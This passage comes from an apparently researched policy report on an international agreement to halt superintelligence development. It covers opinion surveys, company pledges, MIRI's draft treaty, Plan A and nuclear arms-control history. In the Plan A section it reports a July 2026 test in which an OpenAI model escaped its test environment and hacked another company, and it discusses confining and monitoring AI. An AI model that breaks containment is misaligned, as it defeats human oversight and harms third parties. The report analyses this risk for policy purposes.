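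Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with an elite of educated, well-paid managers and professionals, who favoured safety over innovation less strongly. Campaigners trying to reach governments have to deal largely with people like these.

### Whether arguments change minds

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studies an event of the sort that MIRI puts on. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the moderator, the physicist Greg Kestin, raised objections. Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same questions before and after the event. In the main one, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

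Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent, though 61 percent of them gave the same answer both times. The 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed most, rising by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered their answers. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answers and the other eight did not change theirs. Kestin and Soares mention the possible explanation that experts were better placed to follow the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support it.

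The study has no control group, one of its two authors gave the talk, and people who attend an evening lecture on extinction are unusual. Before Soares spoke, their average answer was already about three times the average AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Nobody surveyed them again, so their views may have shifted back within a week. The experiment suggests that newcomers will listen to the argument, which is useful to campaigners, but it did not measure whether anyone became more willing to write to a politician or pay for a ban.

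*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of how well different messages about AI mobilise people. Among the 1,063 people tested, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and harm to children were the strongest. Engagious, a research firm, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to recent cases of AI escaping its restrictions, and bringing up catastrophe only at the end.

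That order might well make people more willing to hear about extinction, but it carries a risk for a ban's supporters. People who join because of jobs want jobs protected, and most proposals for a ban would let companies keep using today's models to replace workers, so the treaty might pass without protecting them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who talked to Ortutay and Sanders, worries about self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35, which a limit on superintelligence would not obviously prevent.

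*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a different experiment, on what people expect governments to do. Some participants imagined leading a country whose security advisers unanimously recommended a military strike to remove a threat, and 38 percent of them authorised it. This group put the chance of the United States and China robustly pausing AI development within the next hundred years at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent among people who had not read the scenario. Their estimates for three other kinds of cooperation were also higher (combined *p* = 0.040). Vivid danger may therefore make an agreement seem more realistic, but even these participants thought a pause unlikely.

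### How much the issue weighs in elections

Voters can agree with a campaign but still base their vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that answer reflects their expectations of other people as much as their own priorities. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Voters who agree have no obvious party to support. Among AP-NORC's respondents, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

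The elections of 3 November 2026 were a better test because people voted on real proposals. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported that month. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organisation Capital B, which also reported that opponents objected to data centres because of electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

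These are reasons for keeping a data centre out of one's own town. They apply equally to a data centre that runs harmless software. The objection disappears if the company builds two counties away, but people who voted out of fear of superintelligence would still object. A ban on frontier development would also let existing data centres keep running today's models, with the same noise and demand for water.

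But local nuisance probably does not explain all of the opposition to data centres. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them with no special rules for AI, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative included AI rules covering safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and retraining for workers, support for the same ban fell to 38 percent. Neither alternative promised cheaper electricity or cleaner air, so about a fifth of voters seem to have objected to data centres partly because nobody was controlling what went on inside them.

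Politicians can connect opposition to data centres with fear of an AI catastrophe. William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by taking up fears about data centres, Common Dreams reports. After Coxon's warning he called for a pause on data centre construction and the development of AI models, arguing that even a 5 percent chance of catastrophe was too great. The ballots show that anger about AI can win elections. For now that anger is mostly about data centres, and a campaign for a treaty would have to redirect it towards AI development.

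### What companies and prominent people have committed to

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not commit them to any particular policy. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and its most notable supporters came from outside the industry. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck, the former military chief Mike Mullen and the former national security adviser Susan Rice, among others. The range of signatories suggests that support is not confined to one party. But none of these people runs an AI company or holds an office with the power to negotiate a treaty.

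Company leaders have moved more cautiously. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that at Davos in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI called for the option to slow down, which would not commit them to doing so. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July likewise asked for the tools to slow development rather than for a pause. Ortutay and Sanders report that by September, leaders of frontier companies were calling for an actual slowdown so that regulation could catch up. However, they promised to support a collective slowdown, which leaves each company free to continue at full speed until one begins.

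It is easy to be cynical about such support, because a company that will slow down only if its rivals do can get credit for being responsible while it keeps racing for as long as one of them refuses. It can also expect a long wait before it has to slow down. Mousicos notes that Congress had passed no federal AI law by the end of October.

The companies can reasonably reply that a conditional offer may be the most anyone could sensibly make, since stopping alone would not remove the danger. Such offers also help a government that wants to negotiate, because it can tell sceptics that the industry has already agreed in principle. One test of the companies' sincerity is whether they will pay for something now, such as trial inspections of their own data centres. They could also say in advance what would satisfy them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that companies build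 on the safety conditions they already set for releasing a model, and work out which conditions would be sufficient for development to resume under an agreement. A company that published such a list would find it harder to change its mind later.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks on safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance would remove a real legal risk for companies that want to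 cooperate on safety, and would stop others from using that risk as an excuse not to.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a second lawsuit, with the opposite aim. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders about a threat to humanity. If the nonprofits won, a court could order these companies to halt that development, which Congress has not done, but it could not order developers in China to stop.

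### What governments have agreed to

The companies made their most definite promises to the White House. On 29 September 2026 they signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary and cover AI in general, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

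These steps could matter later, because auditors who have learned to examine an AI company would be useful under a treaty. But none of them requires a company to slow down or cancel a training run. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that broke them would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would face no legal penalty. Trump has argued against slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. An agreement with China could in principle remove that concern.

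The United Nations offers a forum with far more members. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess what is known about AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others to discuss it. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and neither body can oblige a state to do anything. Their mandate also excludes military AI, which any serious ban would have to cover because a state could otherwise move its frontier project into its defence ministry.

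The US government has little enthusiasm for an international ban. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched the same week, urged governments to have an agreement in operation by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away.

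China speaks much more favourably of international rules. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and for the UN to play a larger role, and in 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But the initiative also asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others from doing so. China could hold all these positions and still refuse a ban. It would have particular reason to refuse one that preserved the American lead while the United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips.

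Direct diplomacy between the US and China has produced more than the UN process, but it has not yet restricted what AI systems either country can train. The incident channel and the talks that Trump and Xi agreed on at their September summit commit the two countries only to communicate, and the late-November meeting in Shenzhen has not led to a ban either.

A hotline between Washington and Beijing could prevent a disaster. If an AI system broke out of an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese computers, American officials could quickly explain that they had not ordered the attack. This only requires each side to believe what the other says in an emergency. A halt to development would require each to believe that the other had really stopped, perhaps for decades, and a hotline gives them no way to check.

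## The argument for drafting a verifiable agreement first, and the drafts so far

Supporters of drafting an agreement first argue that even leaders who want to stop need a way to check on their rivals, which a hotline does not provide. Their argument has four premises.

1. Rival states will not give up an advantage unless they can check each other.
2. Many of the means of checking will take years to develop.
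3. A text that is ready when leaders become willing will save time they may not have.
4. Workable verification can itself make leaders willing to sign.

Someone who puts persuasion first can accept premises 1 to 3 and ask only that the design work go on in parallel, as MIRI does. Premise 4 is a stronger claim because, if it is true, engineers can produce some of the political will that campaigners are trying to build.

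### Which leaders verification could win over

Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, explain that goodwill would not be enough because if countries volunteered their AI chips for monitoring, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. A 2025 University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, adds that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying.

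The payoffs from the earlier race model show which leaders this applies to. Take a leader in the trust dilemma, who values a mutual stop at 4, racing against a rival who has stopped at 3, a mutual race at 2, and stopping while the rival races at 1. Let *q* be the leader's confidence that the rival has really stopped. On average, stopping is then worth

4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*,

and racing is worth

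3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*.

Stopping is better once *q* is above one half. If inspectors could raise this leader's confidence from 30 percent to 80, verification alone would change the decision, without making the leader more afraid of AI. The numbers are only rankings, so the exact threshold means little, but some threshold exists for any leader of this kind.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs of 3 and 4 are swapped. Stopping is worth 1 + 2*q* and racing is worth 2 + 2*q*, so racing is better by 1 however confident the leader is that the rival will stop. Such a leader would welcome the news that the rival had stopped, but would still race. Verification helps here only if it also lets the rival detect cheating and respond before the leader benefits from it.

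Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, raises a problem that inspections cannot solve. Friedman was criticising Plan A, a proposed US-China deal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, but the point applies to any draft. Even if both countries fear uncontrolled AI, they still have to agree on who keeps the technological lead, who sees whose research, and who decides what is too dangerous. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to a stronger international system that exposes military research and reduces the Party's control. Washington would find it hard to accept terms that let China catch up, while Beijing would see terms that preserved the American lead as containment.

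Premise 4 is therefore true of fewer leaders than its supporters need. Verification can persuade a leader to join if they already want a mutual stop but don't trust the rival. It cannot make bad terms attractive, and it does little to persuade a leader who would rather win the race.

### Missing technology and the use of inspectors

Security features built into AI chips would be the most convenient way to check on a rival, because they could report what the chips were doing without an on-site inspector. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a competent state that feared getting caught. They think engineers could then fit the features to existing chips in another one to two years. They had seen no significant progress in the year after the estimate.

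The Plan A team is more hopeful. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, says that equipment for monitoring data centres could be ready in one or two years. According to Friedman, though, the team concedes in its assessment that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track.

Sceptics of premise 2 answer that leaders who wanted an agreement badly enough could send inspectors instead of relying on the technology. MIRI's draft would give inspectors continuous physical access to data centres from the start and require operators to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. This partly supports the sceptics, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off without any new technology.

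But switching chips off would shut down useful AI services, and the alternative is to let a rival's inspectors into buildings that hold commercial and military secrets. Better verification tools would reduce both problems, so leaders would need less political will to sign. The Oxford report supports this middle position, concluding that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware but that others would require major investment. Verifying AI development in data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

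Inspectors also need training, legal authority to enter, and rules about what they may look at, and a frightened president cannot create these quickly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authorities and precedents governments would need to close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. This argument seems the best reply to the sceptics because it applies even if the technology never arrives.

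Some of this work needs no treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation help lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy verification technology. It also recommends shared facilities for testing the hardware and prize competitions funded by philanthropists.

### What a text written in advance is worth

In reply to the objection that states lack the political will for such an agreement, MIRI's *Summary* of its draft says this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't". A crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could quickly create that will. *Introducing Plan A* makes the same point by citing the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real change happens only in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows.

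Arms control treaties can take years to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent talks to produce START I, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear weapons, and leaders who became alarmed about superintelligence might not have that long.

A ready text probably would not have shortened those talks much, because negotiators spend most of their time on what each side will give up. They also tend to discard drafts written beforehand by outsiders or the other side. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, a detailed scheme for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft as written either. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, states that its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law,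 that their numbers are guesses, and that governments should write the real treaty themselves.

They still learned something by writing it. The earlier version proposed a new International Superintelligence Agency, run by a council of 15 states that would decide most matters by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each had a seat, but China and the United States could both have been outvoted on inspections of their own territory, which neither is likely to accept. In the November 2025 version, MIRI replaced the 15 states with the United States and China alone and required them to agree. The earlier version also let developers start a medium-sized training run if the agency didn't respond within thirty days, whereas under the new one they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

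Drafting can expose problems like these years before a negotiation, when they are easy to fix. Governments can also borrow parts of a draft even if they reject the overall deal. A definition of a training run, or a procedure for moving chips between data centres, would be useful in almost any agreement, and MIRI expects separate agreements to cover different parts of its draft. Premise 3 holds for the technical clauses, but a draft does much less to shorten the bargaining over power and money.

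Waiting also has a downside. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's designers expects political will to grow as AI affects more of the world, but says that secret projects become much more dangerous if a deal starts late. The designer would pursue every path in parallel.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. Both countries would have to agree to any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, coordinate monitoring and adjust the technical limits, though either country could veto its actions.

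The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot safely test for that ability, so the draft treats unauthorised development beyond its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This gives inspectors a measurable limit to check, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* lacks.

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
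|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Legal only at a declared and monitored site |

Post-training means further training of a model after its main training run. For models that existed before the agreement, any new training would count as post-training. Post-training has the lower limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall these models, but they could stop people from improving them much further.

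For a run that needs approval, the developer would hand over the code and give supervised access to the data. It could use only training techniques from an approved list, so that nobody could test a new, more powerful method during an approved run. The Technical Body could make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objected.

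### What sixteen chips can do

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The limit on chips has to fit the limits on training, since nobody would be watching a cluster this small. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40 percent utilisation, sixteen of them perform

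16 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵

operations a second. They would need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins. To reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP they would need a hundred times as long, about five years.

Scher and colleagues assume a more skilful developer, who reaches 50 percent utilisation and doubles the number of operations the chip can perform by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. This developer would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Either way, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could break the approval rule within weeks but would need years for a run above the main limit. Scher and colleagues accept that the approval rule could be broken this quickly.

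The limit on post-training is easier to break. The same sixteen chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months at the slower rate and 73 days at the faster one. Someone could download a model that a large company had trained with far more compute and improve it beyond what the agreement allows, without owning enough chips to attract an inspector. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, so the violator would have to compress such a model or choose a smaller one. Governments would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence work to catch such violations.

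Other critics think the limit is far too strict. Companies have already trained models with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take our sixteen chips some 2,500 years, and those models have not caused a catastrophe. The critics can fairly ask why a laboratory with seventeen chips should need a monitor. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows which training run would produce something dangerous, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by roughly a factor of three each year. The largest runs so far used 500 times as much compute as the draft allows. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a run within the draft's limit could match them in less than six years, and a looser limit that is safe today could soon allow dangerous training runs.

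### How governments would carry it out

Once the agreement was in force, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Operators of large data centres would usually keep their chips where they were and accept monitoring, while a university laboratory might have to send its chips to a bigger facility and use them over the internet. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. They would also monitor the factories that make new chips.

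Many of those factories are in Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear energy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a separate agreement. It could do the same for AI without anyone having to settle its status.

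Two rivals who must agree on everything will often deadlock. The basic prohibition would survive this, because the limits stay in force until both countries agree to raise them. Deadlock is more dangerous when better algorithms require lower limits. The head of the Technical Body could lower them in an emergency, but only for thirty days, after which either country could let the change lapse.

The council also approves challenge inspections, short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Taken literally, the requirement for agreement would let China or the United States block a visit to a site on its own territory. Both would still have inspectors at declared data centres and could use their own intelligence services. But a veto would do the most damage when the site is a suspected secret one, and any real negotiation would have to deal with this clause.

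The draft also restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI and into techniques that would undermine verification. It has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, potentially for decades.

MIRI does not expect governments to accept all of this at once, and it sketches six stages as one possible path:

1. The United States and China promise not to launch the first AI cyberattack on the other's power grids, hospitals and similar systems. Each starts tracking its own chips and researching verification.
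2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test the means of verification together.
4. The agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and the balance of power.
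6. The world builds superintelligence with the solutions they have found.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles a measure from stage 2. Whether their talks should lead on to stage 3 is disputed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. Brookings objects that this would treat a dialogue about reducing risk as if it were an arms control negotiation, but MIRI's path requires the dialogue to become one.

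A gradual path also takes time, and the draft may become inadequate as AI improves. Scher and colleagues thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time of writing. They wanted the halt to come before anyone had trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research. The owner of such a model could use it to find better algorithms without any prohibited training runs, so governments would have to control inference as well, which would require much more invasive checks. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, so negotiators would probably have to add those checks.

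### Other plans for an agreement

Andrea Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), written before he founded his campaign, is much shorter than MIRI's draft. It sets the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but also bans using or possessing any system above it. GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, would have had to be shut down. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware, review the limit every year, and promise to negotiate in good faith about outside inspections and an international agency. MIRI's draft describes how inspections would work, and it leaves existing models in use, which makes it easier for governments to win public support.

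*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan to pause the most powerful models for 20 years, starts with national laws and licences and then builds international institutions on top of them. A country can therefore begin without waiting for its rivals, but its companies bear the costs alone until the others follow.

Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. The treaty would allow development above a certain amount of training compute to continue under strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models, of how well companies protect them from theft, and of how companies govern themselves. If the institutes judged the risks unacceptable, they could order a pause.

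Governments would find this easier to sign than a ban, because nobody would have to stop immediately. But the institutes would have to recognise a dangerous system in time, possibly while companies and ministers pressed them to approve it. Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a warning sign because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. The choice between this and a ban depends largely on how much one trusts the tests.

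| Plan | What it forbids | Who must join | Who verifies | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Developing, possessing or using AI above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence | Open to all states | States report on themselves at first; later an international agency | Until the agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence; unlicensed work on the most powerful models | Individual countries first, then a wider group by treaty | National regulators first, then international institutions | 20 years |
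| Existential Risk Observatory, 2025 | Development that safety institutes judge too risky | The United States and China at least | A network of AI safety institutes | Each pause depends on the institutes' judgement |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³, and some research | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, with a shared technical body | No end date; potentially decades |
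| Plan A, 2026 | Rapid progress through automated AI research; AI above a ceiling that rises over time | The United States and China first, then all states with major AI programmes or a part in making chips | Each state checks the others | Until about 2040, or longer if safety requires it |

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026. *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. It is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and every other country follows its own interests. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with a deal and would arrive in 2030 without one. AI would continue to improve until the mid-2030s, although Semafor described the idea as a temporary pause.

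The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then track down existing chips, of which the team expects them to find about 98.5 percent, and move these to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. In the early 2030s they let companies train stronger models, raising the permitted level of ability at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Very large numbers of these systems then work on alignment, and the two governments allow superintelligence only once they are confident of the results.

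Kokotajlo explained the arrangement in a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and all the other countries could see what those companies were doing. Kokotajlo estimated that the monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion initially and then add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre, which makes money a minor obstacle if he is right.

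Plan A has a target date because its designers worry about a long halt. Governments abandon arms control agreements, sometimes within a few years. A secret project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips could eventually catch up, although Plan A's designers estimate that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI possible on ever smaller computers. These are good reasons to doubt that MIRI's halt could last for decades, though MIRI can answer that a deadline does not make alignment easier.

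The two plans differ most over whether to use powerful AI to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, stronger ones may be too dangerous to build, and a misaligned system might not do honest work. Plan A's designers would confine the systems in data centres with connections so slow that stealing a model over the network would take decades, and would have AI from rival companies and countries monitor everything the systems do. Kokotajlo himself cites a security test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. That environment was much weaker than what Plan A calls for, but the escape shows how much would depend on the builders getting every detail right.

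*Additional research for Plan A* reports another objection, from the researcher Tom Davidson. The plan would let companies accumulate enormous amounts of compute while rules kept it from being used for the most dangerous research. Davidson compares this compute to dry tinder, since its owners could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down. MIRI's draft addresses this danger by letting the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Plan A's designers have considered a version that relies more on limiting compute, which they say would also be easier to enforce.

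Plan A is weakest on how the two countries would settle a disagreement. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the work, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way. Leaders would be reluctant to give a rival such power over their economies without knowing the procedure. A Plan A designer replied that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present, and that the team would welcome a better procedure. The reply is reasonable for a first draft, but a government could hardly sign a deal that leaves the procedure undefined.

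The same critic doubts that China would want the deal. Plan A assumes that China will believe it is losing the race, but the critic estimates the American lead in AI at only about eight months, and China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. The designer accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but pointed out that the United States would then have more.

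According to Friedman, the team's members give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and they estimate a 48 percent chance that such an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

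## What earlier arms control treaties show about will and verification

Estimates of how long an AI agreement would last are partly guesses based on earlier treaties. Governments have tried to control dangerous technologies by agreement since 1945, with very mixed results. For each attempt, the useful questions are what made leaders willing to agree, what they could check, and what happened afterwards.

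### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea back to scientists such as Niels Bohr, who warned Churchill and Roosevelt about an arms race in 1944, a year before anyone had a working bomb. After Hiroshima, proposals that would normally have seemed naive became official policy. The secretary of state set up a committee in January 1946, and by March its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had written a detailed plan. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant itself, so there would be less need to catch national operators cheating.

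Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The consultants' version relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch had added penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan under which states would destroy their bombs first and arrange controls later. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

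Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes could have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American government had lost hope in the plan. One of the 43 works on nuclear history's lessons for AI reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Oppenheimer's group had needed only about two months to produce a design, and the public had just seen two cities destroyed, but the governments still lacked terms that both could accept. It is not clear that a better text or a more frightened public would have produced them.

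### The test ban and the fear of fallout

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth, and protest groups formed in several countries. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened political leaders too. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of it ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

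Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted to stop testing, but they could not agree on how to verify a ban. Tests in the atmosphere scatter debris that aircraft can collect far away. An underground test could be mistaken for a small earthquake, so the United States wanted its inspectors to visit suspicious sites at least seven times a year. Khrushchev offered two or three visits. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in August 1963 therefore banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground.

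The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but they moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The historian Paul Boyer has described how American concern about nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963, even though the arsenals kept growing. The treaty had reduced the danger that most directly affected people at home, radioactive fallout in their food. An early AI agreement that protected jobs or restricted data centres could weaken the campaign for a ban in the same way.

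Scientists have since largely solved the problem of detecting underground tests. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that an international network of about 300 sensor stations picked up all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Yet the 1996 treaty banning every nuclear test is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, eight of which had not ratified when Baker wrote, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. When the American Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, much of the network did not exist, and some of the senators who opposed the treaty doubted that anyone could verify it. The network has since been shown to work, but no president has asked for another vote. This is strong evidence against the idea that workable verification makes leaders willing to sign.

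### Nuclear inspections and what they missed

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states could keep their nuclear weapons and all other members promised never to acquire any. Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The other members got help with civilian nuclear power. Some feared that inspections would handicap their nuclear industries, so the nuclear powers volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection too.

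Each member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count and weigh containers, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They usually check material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn it into a bomb. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting diversion by the state.

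The original inspection system covered only plants that states declared. Iraq built secret ones, some of them next door to buildings that inspectors visited, and nearly had a bomb by 1991. The agency found out only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. According to Baker, the system had this gap because negotiators expected intelligence agencies to report secret plants, thought most countries could not build them, and believed that no state would accept wider inspections. After the discovery in Iraq, governments wrote an additional agreement that lets inspectors ask for access to almost any location. Each state must accept it separately, and many have not.

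By one count that Baker cites, seven states have pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none acquired them as a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal before it acquired them. This is a better result than Kennedy expected. But inspectors had missed Iraq's programme, and they got a second chance only because a war exposed it before it produced a weapon. A ban on superintelligence might not allow a second chance.

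### Biological and chemical weapons

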